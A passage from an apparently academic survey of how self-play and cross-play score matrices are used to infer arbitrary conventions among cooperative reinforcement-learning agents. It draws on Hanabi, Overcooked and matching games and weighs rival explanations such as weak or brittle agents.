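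Hu and colleagues trained agents on a close variant, in which nine levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Over 30 seeds, the self-play agents scored 1 with their own partners and failed to coordinate with agents from other runs. Because nine levers tie for the best reward, the expected score between runs is 1/9, or about 0.11.

All the premises are true in the original game. Each team gets the highest possible reward, the runs differ only by chance, and any agent would score 1 with a partner that pulled the same lever. The game's rules list the ten solutions. Hanabi's rules contain no such list, so researchers had to look at how the agents played.

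### The actor-critic agents in Hanabi

Two studies of Hanabi, from 2019 and 2020, provide the classic evidence for the argument. That evidence is now dated, because Forkel and colleagues and *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025) have shown that plain self-play no longer always produces a strong diagonal in this game. Large gaps between self-play and cross-play scores persist in other games. In the nine-card version of Yokai with perfect memory, a standard self-play algorithm scores 7.5 with its own partners and 1.6 with others, according to figures that Chirra and colleagues reproduce.

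In 2019, Bard and colleagues tested agents trained by an actor-critic method, in which a network learns both to choose actions and to predict the score that will follow. The network had a memory of earlier turns, and each learner played 20 billion turns in the main experiments. The two-player matrix includes the ten best of 50 runs, and those ten all had the same fixed settings.

The ten agents scored 20 or more with their own partners. Their scores fell sharply with other partners, and some agents scored essentially zero with everyone else. Under the strict scoring rule, an average near zero almost certainly means the partners lost all three lives in nearly every game by playing cards that didn't fit. Two cautious players who failed to help each other would have scored higher.

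Selecting the ten best makes premise 1 safe, and the fixed settings satisfy premise 2 about as well as any experiment could. Bard and colleagues reasoned that the mixed teams' scores would "simply depend on the compatibility of the different protocols", because the agents did not try to learn from watching their teammates. That rules out differences in how well the agents adapt to a new partner. But the matrix doesn't show why an agent would score zero with all of the others. Such an agent may have unusual conventions, or it may play badly whenever a partner does something unexpected.

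A separate set of tables supports premise 4. For individual agents, Bard and colleagues calculated how often each action by one player led to each possible action by the partner on the next turn. They found that agents from actor-critic runs with similar final scores could give hints very different meanings. One agent used colour hints to mean that the partner could probably discard their fourth card. After a hint of any colour, the partner discarded that card 37% to 45% of the time, compared with about 10% of all actions. Another agent used the different colours to indicate which card the partner should play. The agents also disagreed about which position in the hand a rank hint pointed to.

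Each convention works with a partner that shares it, but a mismatch could ruin a game. The first agent hints red to mean that the fourth card is safe to discard. The second takes red as an instruction to play a particular card, and the team loses a life if that card doesn't fit. When the second agent gives the hint, the first may well discard a card it was supposed to play.

These tables show that training led to conflicting uses of the same hints. They don't show that this conflict caused any particular low score, because Bard and colleagues did not match the agents they inspected to rows of the matrix. The meanings were also tendencies rather than firm rules. After a colour hint from the first agent, the partner played one of their first two cards roughly 30% of the time, presumably because other things in the game also affected the choice.

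### The SAD agents and their response tables

The contrast is even starker in the matrix for Hu and colleagues' SAD agents, which average 23.97 in self-play and 2.52 in cross-play. The teams were about equally good at the game, since their self-play scores were almost the same, with a margin of only 0.04 points on the average. A single bad agent doesn't explain the low cross-play score either, because removing the worst agent from the matrix raises it only to 3.02.

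Premise 2 is the weak premise. Hu and colleagues used four different network designs to give Other-Play a more telling test, so most of the off-diagonal cells pair agents that differ in design as well as in chance events. The paper also gives figures for an earlier self-play agent, which scored 23.99 with its own partner and 20.99 with agents that differed from it only in seed, a gap of 3 points instead of 21. The comparison isn't clean, because Hu and colleagues chose this agent for its cross-play score. Still, it suggests that a good part of the 21-point gap may depend on the differences in design, and it would be a mistake to quote 2.52 as the cross-play score for agents that differ only in seed.

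To find out what the agents were doing, Hu and colleagues made response tables, like those of Bard and colleagues, for the SAD agent with the highest cross-play score and the agent it scored worst with. Each agent played 1,000 games with its self-play partner. The rows of a table are the possible hints, five colours and five ranks, and the columns are the possible replies, discarding or playing the card in each of the five positions. Each cell gives the percentage of times the reply in its column followed the hint in its row on the next turn. Since an agent and its self-play partner follow the same policy, the table shows both how the agent responds to a hint and what response it can expect when it gives one.

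The two tables were very different. When the first agent hinted at the fifth colour, it was telling its partner to discard their first card. The second agent took the same hint to mean that it should play its second card. If the two played together, the first agent's hint about a worthless card would lead its partner to play a different card, whether or not that card was playable.

The clash over the fifth colour is better evidence for premise 4 than a difference in scores could be. The rules don't distinguish the fifth colour from the other four, so they can't make it a natural signal for discarding a first card or for playing a second one. If a team gives this colour a meaning of its own, renaming the colours turns its policy into another that scores exactly as well and clashes with the original. This argument doesn't cover the actor-critic agent that treated all colours alike. Its meaning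 for colour hints conflicted with another agent's, but no renaming of colours turns one into the other, and the only evidence that they were equally good is that the two runs ended with similar scores.

Hu and colleagues call response tables a rough way to decipher an agent's conventions. Each cell averages over every moment of every game, so two tables can differ partly because the agents gave the same hint in different circumstances. The comparison also covers only one of the 66 possible pairs of SAD agents, picked because its members did badly together. Similar clashes plausibly explain most of the other low scores, but Hu and colleagues didn't examine them pair by pair.

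A smaller experiment in the same paper shows that the matrix can miss conflicting conventions. Hu and colleagues trained two separate populations of four agents, with the members of each population learning by playing with one another. Agents scored about 23.5 within their own population and about 20 with members of the other, which looks like good coordination. Yet the response tables showed that the two populations used colour hints in very different ways. Agents from different populations still scored well together because they seldom gave colour hints, and conflicting conventions lower the score only when a situation arises in which they matter.

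Both studies established premise 4 by inspecting the agents' behaviour. The matrices showed only that the agents worked badly together, while the tables showed that they gave the same hints incompatible meanings. If the tables had been nearly identical, the low scores would have needed another explanation.

### Measuring conventions in play

Fukushima and Puphal similarly complain that a lower score in cross-play shows that a convention existed, but not what it was or where in the game the agents used it. A lower score shows even that a convention existed only if the premises above hold. They propose instead to measure how much information a Hanabi player gets from hints beyond their literal content.

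For each card played, the analysis calculates the probability that it won't fit, given only the visible cards and what the hints strictly imply. It then compares the average of these probabilities with the actual failure rate. If players fail much less often than the average predicts, their partners must have been communicating more than the literal content of the hints.

They applied the measure to agents trained by off-belief learning, which produces a series of agents. The first learns to interpret hints only literally, and each later one may read more into them. At the fifth level, 40% of all plays came immediately after a partner's hint about the colour of the card played. Taken literally, such a hint doesn't reveal the card's rank, so these plays should have failed 41.1% of the time, but only 0.8% did. The agents had evidently learned to treat a colour hint as a sign that the card was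 ready to play.

Fukushima and Puphal stopped the agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the hint kept its meaning, and the agents played many of the cards later. They also blocked eight kinds of play in which hints seemed to carry extra meaning. The losses from blocking each kind separately added up to 0.77 points, while blocking all eight at once lowered the score by 1.84, probably because the agents could no longer use one in place of another. The points lost are therefore a poor measure of how many conventions a team has, or how much it relies on any one of them.

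This measure doesn't prove premise 4 either. Fukushima and Puphal point out that a partner who tends to hint at playable cards would also make plays succeed more often than the literal information predicts. That habit might be the sensible one for any team, with no equally good alternative. To show that the habit is a convention, we would need a second team that does just as well with a different meaning for the same hint.

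## Weak agents and unfamiliar situations as other causes

A matrix can have a strong diagonal even if no team uses a convention that the others lack. Some of the agents may be poor players, or all of them may play well with their own partners but badly in unfamiliar situations. Researchers can test for both causes, though poor players are easier to rule out.

### How unequal skill creates a gap

Suppose a single number measures each agent's skill and conventions play no part. The matrix then depends on how two partners' skills combine into a score. Take three agents with a skill of 20 and one with a skill of 4. Three of the six pairs of different agents include the weak agent.

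| Rule for a team's score | 20 with 20 | 20 with 4 | 4 with 4 | Self-play score | Cross-play score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the two skills | 20 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| Skill of the weaker player | 20 | 4 | 4 | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Skill of the stronger player | 20 | 20 | 4 | 16 | 20 | −4 |

If a pair's score is the average of its two agents' skills, each agent contributes the same amount with any partner, so the diagonal and off-diagonal averages are equal. If the weaker agent sets the score, one weak agent among four lowers one of the four diagonal cells but six of the other twelve, so the agents seem to lose a quarter of their score by changing partners. If the stronger agent sets the score, the agents do better on average with new partners.

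The size of the gap under the second rule follows from an identity:

min(sᵢ, sⱼ) = ½(sᵢ + sⱼ) − ½|sᵢ − sⱼ|

The first term adds nothing to the gap, so the gap is half the average difference in skill between two different agents. In the example, the difference is 0 for three pairs and 16 for the other three. The average is 8, so the gap is 4.

Under this rule an agent's skill is its own diagonal entry, so anyone with a real matrix can calculate how large a gap unequal skill would produce. The SAD agents of Hu and colleagues had almost identical self-play scores, so the rule predicts a gap of a small fraction of a point, but the actual gap was 21.45 points.

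Other tasks require both players to get their own part right. Suppose agent i does so with probability pᵢ, whoever its partner is. Agents i and j then succeed together with probability pᵢpⱼ, and the gap between average self-play and cross-play scores equals the variance of the p's (with S − 1 in the denominator). Three agents at 0.9 and one at 0.1 would average 0.61 in self-play and 0.45 in cross-play.

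### Seven hand-written Hanabi agents

Canaan, Togelius and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Rainbow DQN Agent in Hanabi with Unseen Partners*, paired seven agents that follow fixed lists of rules. Programmers wrote the rules, so no agent had picked up habits from a training partner. IGGI, Internal and Outer play only cards that are certain to fit, although Internal doesn't track what its partner already knows and may repeat hints. VDB and Piers also play cards that are at least 60% likely to fit. Flawed gives hints at random and plays cards with as little as a 25% chance of fitting, and LegalRandom picks any legal move. Each pair played 1,000 games, and a team that lost all three lives scored 0.

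| | IGGI | Internal | Outer | VDB | Piers | Flawed | LegalRandom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 15.87 | 12.48 | 15.25 | 16.50 | 16.85 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Internal | 12.48 | 10.20 | 11.81 | 13.39 | 13.67 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Outer | 15.25 | 11.81 | 13.79 | 14.85 | 15.65 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| VDB | 16.50 | 13.39 | 14.85 | 16.06 | 17.23 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Piers | 16.85 | 13.67 | 15.65 | 17.23 | 16.92 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
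| Flawed | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LegalRandom | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The first five agents average 14.6 on the diagonal and 14.8 off it, so they do slightly better with each other than with copies of themselves. For all seven, the averages are 10.4 and 7.1, a proportional loss of 0.32. Lanctot and colleagues found a similar loss, 0.34, on their smallest Laser Tag map, but here the loss comes from the other two agents, which play badly with every partner, including copies of themselves. They lower the off-diagonal average more because they are involved in 22 of the 42 off-diagonal cells and only two of the seven diagonal ones.

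Among the competent agents, the weaker player does not set the pair's score. If it did, the ten mixed pairs would average 13.0. Internal scores 10.20 with a copy of itself but 13.67 with Piers, and Canaan and colleagues remark that weak agents seem to gain from strong partners. Flawed and LegalRandom differ because a player who wastes three lives reduces the whole team's score to 0. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) reports 4,900 simulated games among a similar set of agents. About 1,270 of the 1,300 games with Flawed ended with a third lost life, while none of the games without Flawed did.

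### Row effects, column effects and the remainder

A standard way to separate the quality of individual agents from what is special about a pair is to write each entry as

M(i, j) = m + rᵢ + cⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here m is the general level of the scores. The row effect rᵢ is how much better or worse than average agent i does in the first seat, regardless of its partner. The column effect cⱼ measures the same thing for agent j in the second seat, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder specific to the pair. In a game with a speaker in the first seat and a listener in the second, an agent that sends clear messages but misreads other agents' messages would have a high row effect and a low column effect.

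To interpret a strong diagonal, it makes sense to estimate the row and column effects from the off-diagonal cells alone and use them to predict the diagonal. A team that scores far above its prediction does better than its members' results with other partners would suggest. The differences between the actual and predicted diagonal scores always average out to the gap between the self-play and cross-play scores, so the calculation can't remove the gap, but it shows which teams account for it.

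In the Hanabi table the seats are alike, so each agent's row effect equals its column effect. The next table gives each agent's contribution, which is half the general level plus that effect. A pair's predicted score is the sum of its two agents' contributions.

| Agent | Contribution | Predicted with own copy | Actual | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IGGI | 8.05 | 16.1 | 15.9 | −0.2 |
| Internal | 4.81 | 9.6 | 10.2 | +0.6 |
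| Outer | 6.88 | 13.8 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| VDB | 8.35 | 16.7 | 16.1 | −0.6 |
| Piers | 8.83 | 17.7 | 16.9 | −0.7 |

For Piers and Internal the sum is 13.6, and the pair scored 13.67. All ten mixed pairs scored within 0.4 points of their predictions, so how good each of these five agents is explains almost all of the differences between the pairs' scores.

The same calculation is misleading when it includes all seven agents. It predicts that Flawed and LegalRandom will each score about −10 with a copy of themselves. Hanabi scores can't fall below 0, and both agents score 0, so each has a remainder of about +10. Those two remainders make up more than four fifths of the gap, but they result from the minimum score rather than from copies coordinating especially well. A large remainder is evidence about a pair only if the additive formula fits the rest of the table.

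### When a partner leads an agent into unfamiliar situations

Even when agents are equally skilled, a gap between their self-play and cross-play scores may not come from conventions. As Ni and colleagues explain, self-play improves an agent only in the situations that it and its training partner produce. A new partner may lead the agent into situations where training never corrected its choices. For example, a cook that always received plates on the left counter may respond badly to a plate on the right one.

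Gessler and colleagues call such policies brittle and demonstrate the problem with a small game. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button has two light bulbs, one odd-numbered and one even-numbered, and the pet determines which one lights up. Bob sees the lit bulb and guesses the pet. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong guess loses 10. Bob can always guess correctly, whichever button Alice presses, because odd and even always indicate the same pets. Yet ten pairs trained separately by self-play succeeded with their own partners and failed with others, because each Bob had learned only about the bulbs his own Alice tended to light. A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random got a perfect score with all ten Alices.

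The runs did make different arbitrary choices, since each Alice had favourite buttons, but the choice of button doesn't need to convey a message. A Bob could learn the meaning of every bulb without scoring lower with his own Alice, whereas a Hanabi player can't follow two conflicting readings of the same hint at once.

An agent can even fail in this way with an exact copy of itself. Canaan and colleagues trained a network to play Hanabi with IGGI as its partner. It averaged 11.01 points with IGGI and 0.37 with its own copy. They suggest that the network learned to rely on hints, because IGGI tends to hint at playable cards, but never learned to give reliable ones. IGGI plays only cards that are certain to be playable, so misleading hints to it did no harm.

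To find out how much brittleness matters in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues changed where training games start. Before training and at intervals during it, they let all ten agents play with one another and saved every tenth state of those games. Each agent still trained only with its own partner, but its games started from states drawn at random from the saved ones. It therefore practised in situations that strangers create without training with a stranger. The first three layouts below are from the original Overcooked and the others are from OvercookedV2.

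| Layout | Ordinary training: self-play | Ordinary training: cross-play | Added starting states: self-play | Added starting states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |
| Grounded Coordination Simple | 154 | −55 | 156 | −17 |
| Grounded Coordination Ring | 164 | −12 | 165 | −16 |
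| Demo Cook Simple | 172 | 36 | 170 | 112 |

In the original layouts, cross-play scores rose steeply and no pair still failed completely. Gessler and colleagues conclude that most of the gap in these layouts came from unfamiliar situations. Most of the gap remained in the two Grounded Coordination layouts, where one cook must tell the other about a hidden recipe. Demo Cook Simple falls in between, perhaps because a cook reveals the recipe by putting the right ingredient in the pot, without needing an agreed signal.

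The starting states in this experiment came from games among the same ten agents that were later paired in the matrix, so the runs were no longer independent. Practising from a shared set of states could have made the agents more alike as well as more robust. A stricter test would pair them with agents that contributed no states to the set.

### Off-team learning

Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Off-Team Learning*, tackle the same problem in Hanabi. They start from off-belief learning, in which each agent in a series, called a level, interprets past moves as if the previous level had made them. The method also uses a second network, the belief model, to predict the player's hidden cards. The belief model is trained on games played by one level, but the next level uses it in its own games, which contain situations missing from the model's training data. This mismatch between training and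 use is called covariate shift.

Cui and colleagues' first remedy trains the belief model partly on situations from the next level's games, but the model still interprets every move as if the earlier level had made it. They tested this in a harder Hanabi, with two lives instead of three, to make the problem more visible. The third level's cross-play score rose from 23.05 to 23.76. In a version that also punishes impossible guesses about the hidden cards, the first level's score rose from 16.71 to 21.15. The ordinary belief model produced a possible hand only 83% of the time there, compared with more than 99.5% for the improved one.

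The second remedy deals with the playing agent itself. In each training game:

1. The agent takes one seat, and a different policy takes the other.
2. Whenever the agent is about to move, the belief model deals it an imaginary hand that would make sense if the previous level had made all the earlier moves.
3. The agent learns from what would happen next with that imaginary hand.

The agent thus faces the situations a stranger creates, but it can't learn what the stranger's hints mean, because the imaginary hands are unrelated to the stranger's reasons for hinting.

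Under ordinary three-life rules, the fifth level trained by plain off-belief learning scored 23.99 in cross-play, about 0.3 points below its self-play score. With the new method, it scored 24.24 and the gap shrank to about 0.03 points. The plain method peaked at the third level and then got slightly worse, while the new one kept improving.

Cui and colleagues use the gap between self-play and cross-play as a proxy for covariate shift, although researchers usually interpret this gap as a sign of conventions. Their interpretation is reasonable for off-belief learning, which is designed to bring separate runs to the same solution and so should leave few conflicting conventions. It would be much less convincing for the SAD agents, whose response tables conflict.

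They also tried the method with two different partners, Rank Bot and Clone Bot, which imitates human players, using only 3,200 recorded games for each. The average score rose from 14.47 to 15.66 with Rank Bot and from 16.19 to 16.64 with Clone Bot, and the agents' own fatal misplays fell by 25% and 29%. The gains of 1.19 and 0.45 points are only about 1.4 and 1.6 times the standard error of the difference, so chance could explain them. The agents still scored far below the roughly 23.5 they reached with one another, so practice in a partner's situations, without access to the meaning of its hints, closed only a small part of the gap. This is consistent with conventions explaining most of the rest, but 3,200 games may also be too few, and Cui and colleagues describe their methods as rough approximations.

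### Relabelling one agent

A more direct test uses the game's symmetries. Suppose agents A and B score 24 with their own partners and 3 with each other. Hanabi's colours can be renamed in 120 ways. For each renaming φ, we can create a relabelled agent, φ(A), by showing A every card in its new colour and translating A's colour hints back before they reach B. This agent is exactly as skilled as A and copes with the same range of situations under different names. B then plays with all 120 versions of A.

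If one version scores close to 24, the two agents had learned essentially the same way to play, except for what they do with each colour. Neither is a weak player, and neither fails with every unfamiliar partner. In the earlier guessing game with codes, for example, run Z's Alice uses the actions B, A, D and C for the numbers 1 to 4, while run X's Bob expects A, B, C and D. They score −16 together. If we swap the names of A and B, and those of C and D, the same two agents score 16, the maximum.

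If no version of A does well with B, we learn less. The agents' conventions may differ on something other than colour, such as which position in the hand a hint points to, or one of the agents may be weak or brittle. The best of the 120 versions will also score a little too high through luck, so we should retest it on a fresh set of games.

The recovery test can trace a low score to an arbitrary choice, but it can't show whether the partner misunderstood that choice or had never encountered it. In the light bulb game, for example, we could rename the favourite button of one run's Alice to match the one that another run's Bob knew. The score would rise to the maximum, even though that Bob had failed only because the other bulbs were new to him.

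Hammond, Craggs and colleagues (2024), in *Symmetry-Breaking Augmentations for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, come closest to running this test. Their measure, augmentation impact, is the average of

|J(π₁, π₂) − J(φ(π₁), π₂)|

over pairs of agents and renamings of the colours, with 1,000 games for each combination. It was much larger for SAD agents and for independent Q-learners, another self-play method, than for agents whose training discourages arbitrary choices. This confirms that colour names matter a great deal to SAD agents. But a fall from 20 to 5 counts the same as a rise from 5 to 20, and the average doesn't single out the renaming that would restore a particular pair's score. The full test seems to be still a thought experiment.

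Hammond and colleagues have some indirect evidence about recovery. They trained new agents to play with six SAD agents and then tested them with the remaining seven. Ordinary training gave an average score of 13.09. When the colours were randomly renamed for each training game, the average rose to 15.40, and the agents gave far fewer colour hints. With partners that relied little on arbitrary colour meanings, the renaming made no significant difference (19.27 and 19.39). Colour conventions are therefore one reason unfamiliar SAD agents are hard to play with. The average of 15.40 is still far below the 24 that SAD agents reach with their own partners, and the experiment doesn't show what causes the rest of the gap.

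### What the convention gap can separate

The measure that Fukushima and Puphal apply to Hanabi, introduced in the previous section, is called the convention gap:

Convention gap = average predicted failure probability − actual failure rate

Despite its name, the convention gap isn't a difference between self-play and cross-play scores. It can be calculated for a single team.

In an example from Fukushima and colleagues, hints have narrowed a card down to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. Subtracting the copies in view leaves eight possible cards: one each of red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one each of blue 2 and 5, and two copies of blue 4. Three of the eight would fit, so the predicted failure probability is 5/8. If players succeed with such cards much more than 37.5% of the time, they must know something beyond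 the literal content of the hints.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the convention gap is zero in the long run if three conditions hold:

- The shuffle is fair.
- The partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through their literal results, such as which cards a hint points out.
- The player acts only on what has happened in the game.

Under these three conditions, every arrangement of the cards that fits the record of the game is equally likely, so the literal prediction is correct. In about two million simulated plays that met them all, the convention gap was −0.01 percentage points.

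This makes the measure useful against the rival explanation of weak play. A reckless player who uses only the record of the game fails often, but the prediction for the cards it chooses is just as bad. Flawed failed on 47.1% of its plays in the simulations, against a prediction of 41.8%. The other agents and human players look very different:

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
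|---|---|---|---|
| Seven rule-based agents | 8.0% | 8.6% | −0.64 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People playing with people | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Higher levels play cards that are riskier on a literal reading, and lose fewer lives with them. The figure for people comes from 425 games on a website whose community publishes and teaches a convention system, so it describes trained players rather than people in general. The convention gap doesn't simply measure skill, since those players averaged 18.5 points a game, while level 5, with a smaller gap, averaged 24.2.

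Mixed games between the levels show what happens when one player relies on conventions and the other doesn't. In Fukushima and Puphal's experiments, level 1 scored 21.09 with a copy of itself but only 19.33 with level 5. The mixed score is lower than either agent's self-play score, so the weaker player's limits alone can't explain it. The extra failures came when level 5 took a colour hint as a sign to play the card at once. These plays failed 0.8% of the time when level 5 played with a copy of itself, but 13.3% of the time when the hint came from level 1.

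General brittleness would not explain why the failures occur exactly where the two agents disagree about meaning. But these agents learned in different ways, so the result doesn't transfer directly to a matrix of runs that differ only in seed. Levels 2 to 5 played well together, probably because each level builds on the conventions of the one before.

People may have the same problem. On cards that no hint had pointed to, people who played with people failed only 22.3% of the time, compared with a literal prediction of 68.5%. In another study, people who played with AI partners failed on 84.3% of such cards, more than the predicted 72.2%. This second group may have been acting on signals their partners never sent. But the two groups are different, and as Fukushima and colleagues stress, a negative value doesn't by itself prove that anybody misread a signal.

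### Blocking plays, and the limits of the measure

When Fukushima and Puphal blocked a play, level 5 had to take its next-best move but could still play the card later. A stricter block also stopped the agents from playing a card later if they knew only its colour. This lowered their score by 5.77 points and the convention gap from 21.3 to 3.5 percentage points.

Blocking any frequent play disturbs the game, whatever the play means, so Fukushima and Puphal also blocked plays at random as a control. Blocking the kind of play that contributed most to the convention gap lowered the score by 0.39 points, while random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 is small enough to be chance, so most of the loss from a single block is ordinary disruption. Blocking also pushes both agents into situations they didn't meet in training, so brittleness affects an experiment that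 was meant to isolate conventions. For that reason, Fukushima and Puphal regard the losses as upper limits on what the agents would lose if they could retrain.

The two papers acknowledge several limits of the convention gap. A partner's habit of hinting at playable cards can raise it substantially, as Fukushima and colleagues found when simple rule-based players reached +15.5 percentage points. A value near zero also doesn't prove that the partner's choices carried no extra information. Four of the seven rule-based agents in the table played only cards that were certain to fit, and such an agent's gap is exactly zero whatever its partner does.

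Opposite effects can also cancel. When level 1 played with level 5, the convention gap for level 1's own plays was only +0.1, but this combined a gap of −19.5 for cards that no hint had pointed to with small positive gaps for the rest. The calculation is exact only because Hanabi's rules make it possible to count every hidden card. Nobody can do the same calculation for Overcooked, where brittleness has been the bigger problem.

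## Conventions defined and produced by cross-play scores

A cross-play matrix can be computed for any cooperative task, unlike the convention gap. Some researchers use the matrix to define what a convention is, and others train agents to produce a strong diagonal. Both practices change what a strong diagonal can show.

### Compatibility as a high joint score

The latest version of *ConventionPlay* defines a convention as a set of policies. If the conventions are languages, for example, one set contains every policy that uses English and another every policy that uses French. Knowing which sets two policies belong to should be enough to tell whether they can work together. The paper defines compatibility "in terms of return alone", so two policies are compatible if they score well together, for whatever reason.

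This version doesn't specify how high the joint score must be. An earlier workshop version of *ConventionPlay* did, with two margins, ε and δ, where δ is the larger. Two policies in the same convention must satisfy

J(π, π′) ≥ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − ε

and two policies in different conventions must satisfy

J(π, π′) ≤ min(J(π, π), J(π′, π′)) − δ

The first line allows partners who share a convention to score at most ε below the weaker partner's self-play score. The second requires partners from different conventions to score at least δ below it. A pair whose shortfall lies between ε and δ satisfies neither condition, so this scheme has no category for partial compatibility.

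To find conventions, ConventionPlay trains 30 or 40 agents by self-play with different seeds, computes their cross-play matrix and uses it to sort them into groups. Its main method rescales the scores to the game's reward range and gives each pair of agents the similarity exp(−d²), where d is the distance between their rows in the matrix. Spectral clustering then divides the agents into groups with high similarity inside and low similarity between them. ConventionPlay sets the number of groups in advance, based on prior knowledge of the task.

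### What the average hides

Here is an invented matrix for six agents, with scores from 0 to 10:

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

The self-play score is 10 and the cross-play score is 4, since 12 of the 30 off-diagonal cells contain a 10. The agents in each half of the population are fully compatible with one another, and A loses nothing by switching to B or C. The gap of 6 between the two scores wrongly suggests that the agents depend heavily on their own partners.

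The same averages could come from six agents that each score 4 with every stranger, so that A has no good partner besides its own. They could also come from four agents that work together perfectly and two that fail with every other agent. Someone choosing a partner for A needs to know which of the three matrices they have, but they can't work it out from the gap, which is 6 in all of them.

### Agents that fit several groups

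A seventh agent, G, watches its partner for a while and then adapts. It scores 9 with everyone, including a copy of itself. G can follow both conventions, like a bilingual person who can talk to two groups that can't talk to each other.

The workshop version's definition does not allow G to belong to two conventions. If it did, the second rule would apply to G paired with itself, and G would have to score at least δ less with its own copy than it actually does, which is impossible. The latest version drops these rules and allows conventions to overlap.

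Its grouping methods still put each agent in a single group. With scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the squared distance from G's row to A's is 2.46, the same as to D's, so clustering into two groups must place G arbitrarily. Clustering into three would probably put G in a group by itself, as if it had its own convention, although it is the only agent that works with all the others.

ConventionPlay's second method, matrix factorisation, gives every agent a weight for each convention and predicts a pair's score as

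X̂(i, j) = the sum over conventions s of Z(i, s) × W(s) × Z(j, s)

Here Z(i, s) is agent i's weight for convention s, and W(s) is the score of two agents that both follow s. In the paper's implementation, an agent's weights add up to 1 and training pushes them towards a single convention. Even if G kept a weight of ½ for each convention, the formula would predict a score of 5 with A instead of 9. Weights of 0.9 for both would give the right score with A and D, but would predict 16.2 for G with its own copy, when the maximum is 10. This happens because the formula adds together contributions from every convention two agents share, although they can follow only one at a time.

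Sharing conventions doesn't always let agents coordinate. In Task-Relay, a game from the same paper, two agents make an object in one of five ways by applying a series of tools. One rival method trains agents in levels, each learning to respond to the levels below. When all five ways earned the same reward, its agent scored 87.6% of the maximum with partners that stuck to one way, but only 8.6% with partners that could adapt to several. With the adaptable partners, each agent kept making non-committal moves while it waited for the other to commit. These pairs failed even though both agents could follow the same conventions, so group membership alone couldn't have predicted the result.

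ConventionPlay's own agent learns to deal with this by trying a valuable option first and giving way if the partner doesn't follow. It learns this because its training partners include the original self-play agents and a set of adaptive ones, each trained on only some of the groups. The next table compares it with Fictitious Co-Play in versions of three games where every convention has a different value. Scores are percentages of the highest reward in the game, but 100 isn't possible because many of the test partners can't follow the best convention.

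| Game | Fictitious Co-Play, fixed partners | Fictitious Co-Play, adaptive partners | ConventionPlay, fixed partners | ConventionPlay, adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching one of 8 actions, 20 rounds | 37.4 | 24.0 | 36.6 | 52.6 |
| Meeting at one of 6 landmarks | 56.5 | 53.7 | 60.6 | 66.1 |
| Task-Relay | 38.9 | 14.5 | 44.7 | 53.7 |

The best rival with adaptive partners in the matching game reached 48.1, so the lead there is smaller than it appears in the table. These results show that groups found in a matrix are useful for training. A separate experiment tests whether the groups are correct, using a matching game with ten actions that all have the same reward. The actions fall into four sets of one, one, two and six, and those within a set are interchangeable. Most self-play runs settled on the largest set. Clustering the rows closely recovered the four sets. When test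 partners were evenly spread across the groups, an agent that had practised equally with all four earned up to 40% more than one that had practised with the lopsided population.

### True by definition

In that experiment, the researchers knew the correct groups from the rules of the game. Usually nobody knows them, and the definition then causes a problem. If following different conventions just means scoring badly together, a strong diagonal shows different conventions by definition. The five-step argument set out earlier is then unnecessary, but its conclusion adds no information. Differing conventions can't explain why two agents score badly together if they are defined by those scores.

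The definition drops the requirement that a convention could just as well have been different, and it doesn't depend on why a pair fails. For example, pairs with different favourite buttons in Gessler and colleagues' light bulb game count as following different conventions based on their scores alone, although each Bob fails with other Alices only because their bulbs are new to him.

Weak players cause odder results. All 21 mixed pairs of Canaan and colleagues' seven hand-written Hanabi agents score at least as much as the weaker partner does with its own copy. The workshop version's first rule therefore assigns all seven to one convention, even with ε = 0. This includes Flawed and LegalRandom, the two that play badly with everyone, because they score 0 with their own copies and can't score lower with anyone else.

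Clustering the rows has the opposite effect. The rows of Flawed and LegalRandom are both close to 0 throughout, so these two would probably form a group, although they score nothing together. A task that needs one leader and one follower leads to a similar mistake. Two agents that always lead have similar rows because both do well with followers, but they fail with each other.

Defining conventions by scores has the advantage of ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* describes two teams of cooks that divide the work in the same way but walk different routes. A measure that compares actions treats the teams as different, even though swapping their members doesn't lower their scores.

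Some claims about score-based groups can also be false. A matrix may not divide into blocks at all, and *ConventionPlay* warns that compatibility may not carry over from one pair to the next. If the groups are real, an untested agent that does well with A should also do well with B and C. To explain these scores rather than just predict them, researchers need evidence from outside the matrix, such as which landmark the agents drive to or what their hints mean. *ConventionPlay* names its reliance on scores as its main limitation and suggests adding information about the agents' behaviour.

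### Training agents to be incompatible

Other researchers use the matrix as a training target to produce a varied set of partners, so that an agent trained with all of them can also work with ones it hasn't trained with. Ordinary self-play may not provide this variety, because many runs can end in the same solution.

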